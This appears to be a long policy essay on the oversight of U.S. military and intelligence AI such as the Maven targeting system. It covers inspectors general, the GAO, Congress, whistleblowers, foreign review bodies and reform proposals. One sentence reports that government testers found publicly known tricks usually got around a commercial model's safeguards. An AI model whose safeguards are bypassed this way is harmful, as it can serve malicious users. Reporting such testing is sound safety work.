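The law does not let the Defense Department's inspector general subpoena federal employees to testify, and that matters most when the employee is powerful. When the inspector general examined Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the Signal messaging app to discuss strikes on Yemen, Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The resulting report, DoD OIG (2025), contains one recommendation, on marking classified information, and refers to a companion report for advice on training senior officials.

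The inspector general of the intelligence community has wider legal authority, including a right of "direct access" to every relevant record and employee. But in its *Semiannual Report* (2026), the office complained of substantive delays between October 2025 and March 2026. It has no technical connection to most records outside the intelligence director's own office, so it must ask other agencies for them. Sometimes the subject of the inquiry runs the unit it has to ask, and so has a chance to hide evidence. The office issued no subpoenas in those six months.

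No inspector general can order an agency to switch off a model, discipline an officer or pay a victim.

### What the AI audits examined

In December 2022 Congress ordered the inspectors general who oversee intelligence agencies to audit those agencies' use of AI within two years. They had to assess the agencies' efforts to adopt AI, their compliance with the new law, and whatever was slowing adoption. Congress asked them to check consistency with the intelligence director's ethics principles but did not ask how often the systems made mistakes.

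The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 15 legal requirements and found that the agencies could not complete 10 of them until the Office of the Director of National Intelligence acted. The FBI had met three of the other five, and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office had met four. Neither had sent Congress a report on its AI work that was due in June 2023.

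The FBI also told the auditors that vendors may put AI into products without giving buyers the technical details to verify it. An agency that does not know a product contains a model can hardly keep logs for that model. The auditors made five recommendations. A Department of Justice OIG status list from May 2025 indicates that at least three were still open, including the overdue report to Congress.

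Other audits were less revealing. Department of Energy OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) found the department mainly responsible for only two of 13 requirements. Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025) gives its main finding in the title. The NSA Office of the Inspector General published only one sentence of results, saying that the agency could strengthen its governance and oversight of AI. The intelligence community's inspector general audited the director's office and, in a 2025 half-yearly report, described finding barriers to faster AI adoption.

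The Pentagon's inspector general set out to examine how the department's AI office develops policy and how it buys and builds AI. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) reports that the policy was so far behind schedule that the evaluators dropped the review of buying and building. A document defining the office's responsibilities, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. The evaluators said they would consider reviewing the buying and building later, but no such evaluation seems to have appeared.

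The AI office completed one of the two recommendations before the report came out, and Federal News Network reported that it later published the missing directive. An accompanying instruction was also due. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (June 2026) announced that the inspector general was starting to check recommendations still open from five reports, including the 2024 evaluation. Two of the others were classified, and two concerned quantum technology.

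### The Maven evaluation

The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) finished a joint evaluation of Maven on February 10, 2026, 18 days before the Iran campaign began. The NGA runs the part of Maven that analyzes imagery, and the Pentagon's AI office runs the rest.

The report is classified, but the NGA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) summarizes it. The evaluators assessed how effectively the NGA had brought Maven into its own work and supplied it to the military, and found "significant progress". They also found that the NGA had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop and maintain, although they described this as outside the evaluation's scope. They recommended a documented process with milestones, a maintenance plan and a way for users to request improvements.

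The summary doesn't cover how often Maven mislabels a vehicle, how users check its detections or what happens after a mistaken strike. The classified report may, but outsiders can't tell. The secrecy is also somewhat inconsistent. The public database entry for DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* lists one open recommendation and withholds its text as classified, but the NGA's inspector general printed a recommendation from the same evaluation in an unclassified report.

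In March 2026, shortly after the war began, the NGA's inspector general started work on two "management alerts" about the agency's support for targeting and for the military's regional and functional commands. The timing suggests a connection with the war, but the objectives of both alerts are classified. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general issued an evaluation of how well the department had carried out its plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm (DoW OIG, 2026). That subject is closer to Barakat's complaint than anything in the public account of the Maven evaluation.

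Seven inspector general reviews of defense or intelligence AI from late 2024 to early 2026 have left a public record. Reports are public for four of them, which cover the Pentagon's AI office, the FBI and DEA, the Energy Department and the Treasury. Only summaries are public for the other three, which cover the NSA, the intelligence director's office and Maven. None of these public accounts seems to give an error rate for any system. Meanwhile the use of AI has grown quickly. Every combatant command now uses Maven, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

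### The Government Accountability Office

The GAO works for Congress, so the president does not direct its audits. Agencies must generally give it their records, including classified ones, and it can sue if they refuse. It lost its best-known lawsuit, over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, in 2002 and did not appeal. The GAO usually relies instead on negotiation and on complaints to the committees that asked for its reports.

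The GAO's access is weaker for intelligence. It cannot sue for records that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence generally keeps it from reviewing core intelligence work that the intelligence committees oversee. The GAO may therefore be able to examine the Pentagon's side of Maven more easily than the NGA's.

The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the government's central purchasing agency. It recommends that all four collect and share lessons from their purchases, and all four agreed. This could help a buyer ask for better test data, but the GAO did not set out to measure whether the software worked on the battlefield. An earlier GAO report, described in FEDweek's *Federal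 Manager's Daily Report*, found that the Pentagon needed department-wide guidance on buying AI, and the Pentagon agreed.

An agency may agree with a GAO recommendation and still not carry it out. In May 2025 the GAO had 79 priority recommendations for the Pentagon, on all subjects. By the following summer the department had carried out 17, according to the GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). The GAO added seven and took 16 others off the priority list, leaving 53.

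### What Congress learns and what it can do

The law requires the executive branch to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit the first notice to the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees, eight people in all. These members often hear the briefing without staff who could suggest technical questions. The armed services committees oversee the military, and a separate law generally requires written notice to them within 48 hours of certain lethal operations outside declared war zones. That law does not seem to require officials to disclose in the notice whether software helped choose the target.

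In the defense act for 2024, Congress required the Pentagon to report changes to its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires periodic reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Maven probably falls outside both requirements because a person approves each strike.

The defense act for 2026 told the Pentagon to form a team within the department to assess the department's own AI models, with a common method due in 2027 and reviews of major systems due by 2028. The intelligence community's inspector general says its earlier work with Congress on the use of AI by the director of national intelligence led to several provisions in the intelligence act for the same year. That act also requires the director to keep up-to-date rules on buying and using AI, including rules on documentation and audits, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional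 Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026).

Some of what Congress tells intelligence agencies is secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51*, on the intelligence bill for 2026, has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has restricted a particular AI program or demanded its error rates.

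A committee can subpoena records, but if officials refuse, it depends on the Justice Department to prosecute them or on a slow lawsuit. Threatening to withhold money often works better. In the defense act for 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of the boat strikes. It could do the same for Maven's test results, but only if the committee's majority wants them. A member acting alone can do little more than write letters and ask questions in public.

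A member of Congress who learns of a problem has trouble warning the public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. But the House or Senate can punish a member who breaks its secrecy rules, for example by removing them from a committee.

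### Independence since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. A 2008 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice of each removal, and a 2022 amendment requires detailed, specific reasons. Trump gave neither, and Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal trial court in Washington ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the eight, because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

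The ruling leaves the notice requirement with little force. A president who ignores it may lose in court and still have a new inspector general in place. An inspector general deciding whether to investigate a targeting system that the president has praised now has good reason to fear dismissal. The dismissals don't prove that later audits were biased, and a president's own appointee can still criticize the administration.

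Staff cuts may have a larger everyday effect. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that the average cabinet department's inspector general had over 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024, and that these offices were issuing fewer audits and investigations. The intelligence community's inspector general left in January 2025. In March 2025, the acting head reported that the office had delayed or deferred all of its discretionary work. A new inspector general, Christopher Fox, has since reorganized the office, which had 12 continuing projects by March 2026. None of the public descriptions mentions AI, though one project concerns an unnamed sensitive program.

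The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, is in a worse position. It held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, leaving one. Felten and Travis LeBlanc won their case before a trial judge, but an appeals court has kept them out of office. The board does not seem to have regained a quorum, and without one it can't open new reviews or issue reports in its own name.

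The Pentagon's operational testing office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that this would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. The office could have been a natural place to ask how Maven's detectors perform at night or in snow. The military services still run their own tests, but they want the systems to succeed, and fewer independent people will now check their plans and results.

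### Reporting a fault from inside

Suppose an engineer working on Maven learns that her company left the night images out of a test report. She can report this to the government's program office or the Pentagon inspector general's hotline, as long as she sends classified details through a classified channel. The inspector general must protect an employee's identity unless disclosure is unavoidable. But in September 2025, Hegseth told senior officers there would be "no more anonymous complaints" in the military's inspector general system. It is unclear how far that applies to the Pentagon-wide office, whose duties Congress set by statute.

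If she works for an intelligence agency or one of its contractors, she can also use a procedure for reporting an "urgent concern", meaning a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. A hidden test failure might qualify, but a policy disagreement does not, and a complaint that commanders accepted too many false alerts probably would not.

The procedure has three steps:

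1. The inspector general of the intelligence community has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is urgent and appears credible.
2. If so, the director of national intelligence has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general finds an urgent complaint not credible, the employee may still go to the committees, following the director's instructions on security.

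These deadlines have failed to get some complaints about top officials to Congress promptly. In 2019 the inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president was urgent and credible, but the acting director kept it from Congress for weeks on the Justice Department's advice. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what is urgent. Even so, a complaint that an intelligence employee filed in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, reached congressional leaders only in February 2026.

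The intelligence community's inspector general recorded seven new complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, and none had reached Congress through this procedure by the end of that period. The office decided that three were not urgent and that two complainants were ineligible. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open. In one of the three cases judged not urgent, more evidence arrived after the 14 days had passed, and the office said it might still investigate. A complaint about an AI system could easily run into the same problem, because auditing a model takes more than two weeks.

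One of the ineligible people had accused a defense contractor of misusing top-secret material. The employer was not part of the intelligence community, so the office passed the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and law enforcement. By that reasoning, where the engineer should report the same fault could depend on whether she works on the NGA's part of Maven or the AI office's part.

A whistleblower's protection from retaliation depends on whether she works in intelligence. An employee of an ordinary defense contractor can complain to the inspector general and later sue the company, though the government could claim the state secrets privilege in that suit. Someone in intelligence work generally can't sue. She must first complain to her agency's inspector general, and may then request a review by a panel of inspectors general from other agencies. The panel can only recommend a remedy.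 In March 2026 the intelligence community's inspector general was still evaluating 28 requests for such reviews. Losing a security clearance can end a career, and courts rarely question a decision to revoke one.

Few claims of retaliation succeed. The intelligence community's inspector general completed six such investigations in the same half-year and upheld one in part. The NSA's inspector general closed six between October 2024 and March 2025 and upheld none. Some of the claims may have been weak, but an employee deciding whether to speak up would notice how rarely they succeed.

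Someone who gives classified information to a newspaper has no legal protection for doing so. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst, gave a reporter documents about drone strikes and received a 45-month prison sentence in 2021. Nondisclosure agreements must state that they do not override the right to report wrongdoing lawfully. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency added that statement to all of its agreements only after its inspector general reviewed them in 2024.

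In practice, a complaint also needs someone who knows both how a model fails and how the government uses it, or a log that connects the two. Engineers at a company like Anthropic know how their models fail but may not be able to see what the Pentagon does with them. An operator who sees a bad alert may not know whether it was an accident or part of a pattern.

### Is internal oversight enough?

The case for relying on these bodies is stronger than their AI record suggests. They can read material that a court may never see, and they have exposed serious problems in secret programs. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general documented interrogation methods that went beyond what the Justice Department had approved. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor a former Trump campaign adviser. Neither inquiry required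 a plaintiff with standing or risked revealing a secret in open court. Officials may also speak more frankly to an auditor who cannot award damages.

Those investigators could rely largely on documents and interviews. An inquiry into a detector also needs the model, the data and someone who can run the model again. The intelligence community's inspector general recognized this kind of problem early, and *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (Federal Times, 2019) described the office's effort to work out how to oversee AI. Published audits since then have mostly dealt with strategies, deadlines and barriers to adoption.

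The public evidence gives little support for the claim that internal oversight is enough, because it contains no example of an inspector general who tested a military or intelligence AI system, found that it made too many mistakes and got an agency to change it. Defenders of internal oversight can reply that the important audits are classified, which may be true, and a committee member with access could judge. Inspectors general may be able to do this work, since they can already hire specialists and obtain test records. Congress told them in 2022 to look for whatever was slowing AI down, and it could next order them to report error rates by condition, the faults that users reported, and what the agency did about them.

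## Audits by outsiders with security clearances, and other proposals

No American inspector general seems to have published an error rate for a military AI system. One proposal is to have outside auditors with security clearances inspect an agency's classified systems. Like inspectors general, these auditors would not need standing or have to overcome the state secrets privilege, but unlike them, they would not answer to the head of the agency. No such audit of a targeting or watchlisting system seems to be on public record in any country, but several countries already do some of this work.

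### How an audit would work

Suppose Congress ordered an outside audit of Maven's vehicle detector.

The Pentagon could appoint and pay the auditors, since it knows which experts understand targeting software and already hold clearances, but a firm it hires will want the next contract. Auditors appointed by Congress or the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be more independent, although a hostile committee could pick people who want the program to fail. A fixed fee and a single nonrenewable term would remove most of the auditors' reason to please either side.

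The executive branch grants clearances, so it can keep auditors out. It can spend months on a background check, revoke a clearance, or decide that a cleared person has no need to know, as it did with the Al-Haramain charity's lawyers. These checks reduce the risk of a leak. Congress could keep them and still limit the executive's power to exclude auditors by requiring a written reason for each refusal and a deadline for admitting a substitute.

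The auditors would work in a secure room, without phones or their own laptops. A room at the Pentagon would be cheaper and keep the secrets in one place, but Pentagon officials would decide when the auditors work and which computers they use. A secure room at the GAO would avoid that problem, though the Pentagon would have to move the model and the video there.

Auditors can usually count a model's errors without its weights, the numbers that training produces, by feeding in video and recording the output. They do need the version that soldiers use, and they can confirm that they have it by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. They also need the logs, because a fairly accurate detector can still do great harm if operators never check its alerts. The contractor may object that it owns the model, and it may win that argument unless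 the contract includes audit rights.

The Pentagon's own test images are ready to use and already labeled, but they may leave out the hard conditions. Auditors who collect their own images need advice on the conditions soldiers face. They also need many images, because even honest auditors could pass a bad system by testing too little. If a detector raises no false alerts on 100 night images of harmless trucks, its true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Auditors would need about 3,000 such images without a single false alert to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

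The classified report would go to the defense secretary and the congressional defense committees at the same time. The Pentagon should see a draft first, since auditors can misunderstand what they saw. But officials might talk the auditors out of a correct finding, so the auditors should give the committees every version along with the Pentagon's comments.

A public summary is harder to write because it has to say more than that the detector "performs well" without revealing a weakness an enemy could use, such as that it fails in snow. The auditors could say that the detector failed in three of the eleven conditions they tested, without naming the conditions.

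Finally, the Pentagon might ignore the findings. Congress could require it to suspend any system that fails an audit, but commanders might then lose a useful tool in the middle of a war because of a fault that hardly matters there. A better rule might let the secretary keep the system running by signing a waiver that describes the fault, expires after six months and goes to the committees. The secretary could repeatedly renew the waiver, but could not later deny knowing about the fault.

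An audit could include every one of these steps and still be empty. A committee with access to the file could look for these signs:

| Step | Sign of capture or an empty audit |
|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | The auditors also sell services to the agency, or it decides whether to rehire them |
| Clearances | Critics lose their access and milder colleagues keep theirs |
| Premises | Agency staff watch the tests or keep the auditors' notes |
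| Access | The hash of the tested file doesn't match the software in use |
| Tests | The agency supplied every image, or the sample was too small to reveal a fault |
| Classified report | Findings soften after the agency reads the draft, without new evidence |
| Public summary | It praises progress and contains no result that could have come out badly |
| Follow-up | The auditors repeat the same recommendation year after year |

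Barakat, who lost his arm in the Barisha strike, would benefit only indirectly from an audit. Auditors could run the 2019 detector on that night's video and tell the committees what it had reported and how often it made mistakes in the dark. The committees could then demand a repair, but Barakat would get no money and might not even learn the result. An audit could do more for Bilal Abdul Kareem, the journalist who believed he was on a kill list. If auditors found that a program had mistaken his interviews for ties to militants, they could press the agency to remove him from the list, which would make him safer even if he never learned of it.

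### The Netherlands

Two Dutch bodies supervise the country's civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and its military one, the MIVD. The TIB rules in advance on the services' requests to use certain powers, and it handled 4,615 requests in 2025. The Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services, or CTIVD, checks what the services then do. It is probably the closest working model for an audit by outsiders with security clearances. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the CTIVD has direct access to the services' systems, can question employees under oath and may hire outside experts. It reviews whether the services obey the law and leaves it to others to judge whether their methods are effective.

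CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) examines bulk datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people and organizations of no interest to the services. The committee found three problems that matter for AI:

- Some departments used bulk data for supporting tasks, a category that includes improving models, without following the rules on how long to keep data and who may see it. The committee called this unlawful.
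- Employees had access to restricted data without being authorized, or after their authorization had ended. The services had discovered and reported most of these cases themselves.
- The logs showed who had looked up which data, but often not whether that person had been allowed to. The access rules had changed over time, and people had moved between departments.

The committee published all of this without a classified version or annex, which shows that detailed criticism of secret work can be made public. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, interprets the first finding as a sign that the services train their own AI on citizens' data, in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in order* (2026). The committee mentioned improving models, which makes that plausible, but it did not say so directly.

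Two ministers replied to the critical report in the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). They accepted most of the recommendations and agreed that the supporting uses lacked a legal basis, but did not promise to stop those uses. They said the datasets involved held mostly technical data, and they wanted to discuss with the committee what to do until there is a new intelligence law. They also refused to create a method for deciding when to assess several datasets together, because nearly harmless datasets might then fall under strict rules. This refusal leaves a gap in the oversight of AI, since a list of phone subscribers and a record of phone locations reveal far more together than apart.

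On most subjects the CTIVD can only make recommendations. In December 2023 it told the services that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no legal basis. The ministers disagreed, and at the end of 2025 the committee was still waiting for promised rules. It has more power over complaints and, under a temporary 2024 law, over a few other matters. After a complaint from Bits of Freedom, it ordered the services to destroy bulk data they had kept too long, in a decision published in June 2022.

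CTIVD examines systems in use. In 2022 it found that the services did not understand their automated tools for searching open sources well enough to ensure they were using them lawfully. In September 2025 it began reviewing how the services use AI, to map the uses and estimate the risks to citizens. It does not seem to have published the results yet.

The Dutch system offers a person in Kareem's position more than a lawsuit gave him. The AIVD usually tells people who suspect surveillance that if they know they pose no risk to national security, they may assume it is not using its powers against them. Anyone unsatisfied with that answer can go to the CTIVD's complaints department, which can search the services' systems itself but may not reveal their secret methods. In 2025 the department received 69 complaints, settled nine informally and reached formal decisions on six. It upheld all six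 at least in part. Many of the complaints about the MIVD concerned slow security screening, so the figures are weak evidence about surveillance. Dutch law also requires the minister, in principle, to consider after five years whether to notify people on whom the services used certain intrusive powers.

### Britain

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees surveillance by the intelligence agencies and the police. His office, IPCO, inspects them with help from the Technology Advisory Panel. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes six panel members, three of them academics and three with backgrounds in the defense industry or the intelligence agencies. Each has a contract for 20 days a year, 120 in total. The chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, says she works more than her 20. The three main intelligence agencies had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024–25.

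A 2016 law created the panel to advise on changing technology and on ways to use surveillance powers with less intrusion on privacy, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. The panel cannot give orders. Its members join inspections and help inspectors phrase technical questions and understand the answers. The clearest example of their value dates from 2019, when inspectors found serious failures in how MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, handled data it had collected under warrants. IPCO called the panel's support "crucial" in such an investigation that year.

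IPCO also examines systems in use. Its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* describes an inspection program that covers AI tools for preparing applications, analyzing the collected data, and deciding what to share or delete. The program also covers AI features in ordinary commercial software. IPCO (2025) published the panel's framework for judging whether a use of AI is proportionate, but it does not seem to have published a finding about the accuracy of any particular tool.

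There are some reasons to doubt the panel's independence. Half its members are former insiders, and Computer Weekly understood that the commissioner had not consulted the panel before approving a secret order against Apple. But insiders know where to look for problems, so a mixed panel is probably better than one of academics alone. A worse warning sign came in June 2025, when the BBC reported that MI5 had persuaded IPCO to change a report on a violent neo-Nazi agent by giving it false information. IPCO's inspectors had relied on what MI5 told them, much as the judges in *Horn v. Huddle* relied on government lawyers about the station chief's cover.

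Even when overseers learn of a mistake, they may not tell the person it affected. In 2024 IPCO investigated nine potentially serious errors involving communications data. Police trying to help people in crisis had gone to the wrong addresses. The commissioner decided that nobody at those addresses had suffered significant harm, so his office did not write to any of them.

Britain also has the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which accepts complaints from people who suspect surveillance but have no proof. It can examine secret evidence and award compensation. Someone who loses usually learns only that the tribunal did not rule in their favor, which keeps secret whether the agencies watched them lawfully or not at all. For Kareem, a similar tribunal with power over military targeting would have been far better than a dismissal for lack of standing.

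### Canada

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can review any department's national security work, which avoids the American problem of splitting oversight of one system among several inspectors general. It has a right to all information that departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material, except cabinet confidences. On October 27, 2025, it notified ministers of its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), which covers tools in use or being tested. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) mentions a pilot at the Canadian intelligence service to transcribe audio and translate documents. No findings from the review seem to be public yet.

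An earlier NSIRA review is closer to watchlisting. It examined how Canada's border agency compared air passengers' data with sets of indicators to select people for more thorough checks. NSIRA found that the agency often could not justify its choice of indicators, which created a risk of discrimination. A court might never have considered this problem, because a traveler who waited longer at the airport would not have known why.

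NSIRA sends its classified reports to the responsible ministers, and the prime minister presents the agency's annual public summaries to Parliament along with the departments' replies. NSIRA cannot force a department to follow its advice, but a department that refuses usually has to do so in public. In 2024, NSIRA completed nine reviews with 45 recommendations. It also sent Parliament its first special report, on how officials had shared intelligence about Chinese interference in Canadian politics.

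### Government AI institutes

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and Britain's AI Security Institute employ the kind of technical staff an audit would need. They test models mainly before release and under voluntary agreements with the companies. In late 2024 they jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute found that publicly known tricks usually got around the safeguards it tested. Some of the work is classified. In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force with the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to study models' national security risks, and the president's June 2026 order added a classified hacking benchmark.

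These tests mostly measure what a malicious user could do, so they would not show how a language model performs inside Maven, with secret data and rushed operators. The institutes sometimes test a model again after its release, but they have no general authority to inspect how the military uses one. Companies have repeatedly given the institutes early access to models, which weakens the objection that outsiders cannot test valuable models safely.

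### Deeks's remedies and Patel's objections

Ashley Deeks, whose book popularized the idea of the double black box, wants Congress to do most of the work. Patel lists her main proposals:

- a statute that restricts high-risk national security AI and bans AI from nuclear command and control
- regular reports to Congress, like those on covert action
- notice to Congress of certain decisions, like the notice that presidents must give after sending troops into hostilities
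- a joint House and Senate committee on AI
- an expert board with access to secrets, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the existing models for covert actions and troop deployments fit, because each of those is a separate event, whereas a targeting system may run all day. If Congress had required notice of every target that Maven helped to strike in the Iran campaign, it would have received more than 300 notices a day. Congress would need a narrower trigger, perhaps a new model version, a changed alert threshold or a credible report of civilian deaths. Patel also asks whether legislators would need simulations or case studies to understand what they received, and whether their staffs have the expertise.

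Deeks also asks agencies to explain publicly why they use AI and how they test it. Patel expects these explanations to be boilerplate and would prefer that Congress specify what agencies must disclose. She suggests declassification reviews or unclassified summaries of the secret inventories of high-impact AI, minimum staffing for civil liberties offices, and direct reporting from those offices to congressional committees. She would also consider separating the two jobs of chief AI officers, who must promote AI and check that it is safe, but she worries that this could sideline the people doing the checking.

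The expert board would be the natural place for cleared auditors to work. But like the body it is modeled on, it could lose its quorum if a president removed members. Courts might strike down a law protecting members from dismissal, given their current view of presidential power. Placing the board under Congress would avoid that problem, but the board could then only investigate and advise.

Patel was also skeptical in July 2025 that technology companies would restrain the government. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its two bans is a counterexample, but the government's response supports her more general point.

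Under these proposals, a joint committee might learn how often Maven mistakes a truck for a launcher, and it could cut off funding or change the law. Barakat would get nothing unless the committee also wrote a law to compensate him. Deeks expects the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to ask about a system's training data and error rates. Patel is not sure it would, and suggests that Congress require agencies to disclose this information. The court could also examine AI when it reviews the rules for warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, which targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024. A judge could then reject a careless selection method, but the people it selected would not find out. The court has no role in kill lists, so its reviews would not cover Kareem's case.

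### Mandatory logging

All the other proposals depend on someone keeping records. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) recommends practices for American national security agencies, including on accountability. It calls these practices "a floor, rather than a ceiling", but agencies could choose whether to follow them. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but exempts military systems.

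A useful law would require agencies to keep the records that an inquiry into Barisha would need, including the model version and the operators' actions. The Dutch findings show why those records should also include the rules that applied at the time. If Maven's log showed that an operator approved an alert in four seconds, investigators would still need to know whether that week's instructions required a second check.

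The Dutch ministers accepted the need for better logs but warned about storage and the time it takes to change old systems. The storage needed depends on what an agency keeps. If 100,000 users each took 200 logged actions a day, at a kilobyte per action, the log would grow by about 20 gigabytes a day. One drone sending video all day at five megabits per second would produce 54 gigabytes. An agency could keep every action and save the video only around strikes and reported mistakes.

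A central log would also attract spies, and operators who know that investigators may read it might hesitate in an emergency. Encryption and separate storage can reduce the risk from spies. Making operators hesitate is partly the purpose of the log, although a crew under missile attack is more justified in deciding quickly than an analyst building a watchlist.

With a good log, an inspector general or auditor could reconstruct the Barisha strike or find out which score put a name on a list. But the log helps only if someone examines it. The government could still claim the privilege over it in Barakat's lawsuit, and Kareem would have no right to see his entry.

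### Notice to legislatures

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose that the government notify a legislative committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorizing certain autonomous cyber weapons. The rule would cover offensive systems that can start an attack without a person approving it, if the attack could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had completed an internal review of who was responsible and had weighed the expected harm to civilians. The committee could question the reviewers in a closed session, on the theory that several people find it harder to keep up a false story than to sign a false form. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of that theory in classified oversight.

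They also admit a serious weakness. The duty would begin only when the government decided that its internal review had established a commander's responsibility, so a government could avoid the duty by never deciding. To fix this, they would have the authorization itself trigger the notice. That closes the gap for systems everyone agrees are covered, but an agency could still keep a system outside the rule by having a person click "approve" on each action.

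Another problem is that most legislative committees could not legally receive the notice. Malik and colleagues compared bodies in six countries and concluded that, at most, the American intelligence committees could receive it under current law. Britain's committee can consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing, and Australia's may not review particular operations at all. The researchers read the statutes themselves, then had three instances of a language model repeat the exercise. All three also found that only the United States clearly qualified. This is fairly weak confirmation, since instances of the same model may misread the statutes in the same way.

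Even in the United States, the rule would fit existing law only for operations that run under intelligence authority. The military has to report certain lethal operations within 48 hours, but it can cover three months of cyber operations in a single briefing. Congress could change that by amending one statute. Malik and colleagues think Canada offers a good model for other countries. A minister there who blocks a committee of parliamentarians from reviewing an ongoing operation must give reasons, and must allow the review when the operation ends.

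The proposal would not have covered Barisha, because a commander approved the strike. Under a version that covered targeting software, a committee could have learned in 2019 that the Pentagon was using a detector with problems at night, if the Pentagon's reviewers had found any. The committee would then have had some chance to object before Barakat was hurt. Such a notice would help Kareem less, because it would probably not name him, and nobody on the committee would know he was a journalist unless the agency mentioned it.

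### Compensation without proof of fault

All of these proposals could send evidence to someone with power while leaving the victim with nothing. Compensation without proof of fault would pay the victim but send no evidence to anyone with power. The United States already pays people with certain vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A similar fund for military AI might pay any civilian injured by an American strike, whether or not software caused the mistake. Barakat would have to prove his injury, the strike and that he was not a fighter. He would not need the detector's specifications, so the government would have much less to withhold under the privilege.

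The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a related idea, "war torts". As Malik and colleagues describe it, the state rather than an individual would be responsible for harm from autonomous weapons, so no one would have to prove that a soldier intended what a machine did. It might still leave Barakat out, because a person ordered the strike and an honest mistake does not always violate the law of war. A fund that paid for the injury itself would avoid both problems.

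A thousand payments of $100,000 would total $100 million, about 0.01 percent of a roughly trillion-dollar defense budget, so cost is not a strong objection. Congress has already authorized the Pentagon to make voluntary payments to civilians, but the department has rarely used the money.

A stronger objection to paying claims is that fighters and their families could pose as civilians, and the evidence against them might be secret. The military decided Barakat's claim itself and rejected it, so an independent panel with security clearances should decide such cases, perhaps as Britain's tribunal does. Payment might also reveal that the United States carried out a secret strike, but the government could sometimes pay without admitting responsibility, as it did for the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655.

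A compensation fund could also weaken the Pentagon's incentive to prevent mistakes. If the Treasury paid and the Pentagon never examined the cause, the same detector could lead to a strike on another truck the next week. Congress could take each payment from the budget of the program involved and require auditors with security clearances to examine the software whenever it had flagged the target. The payment could be made before the auditors report.

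The fund would help much less with secret lists. It could pay a traveler for missed flights and hours in detention, because those losses are visible whatever their cause. But paying Kareem for being on a kill list would confirm that he was on it, and money would not protect him from the next strike. He would need someone who could check the list and remove his name.
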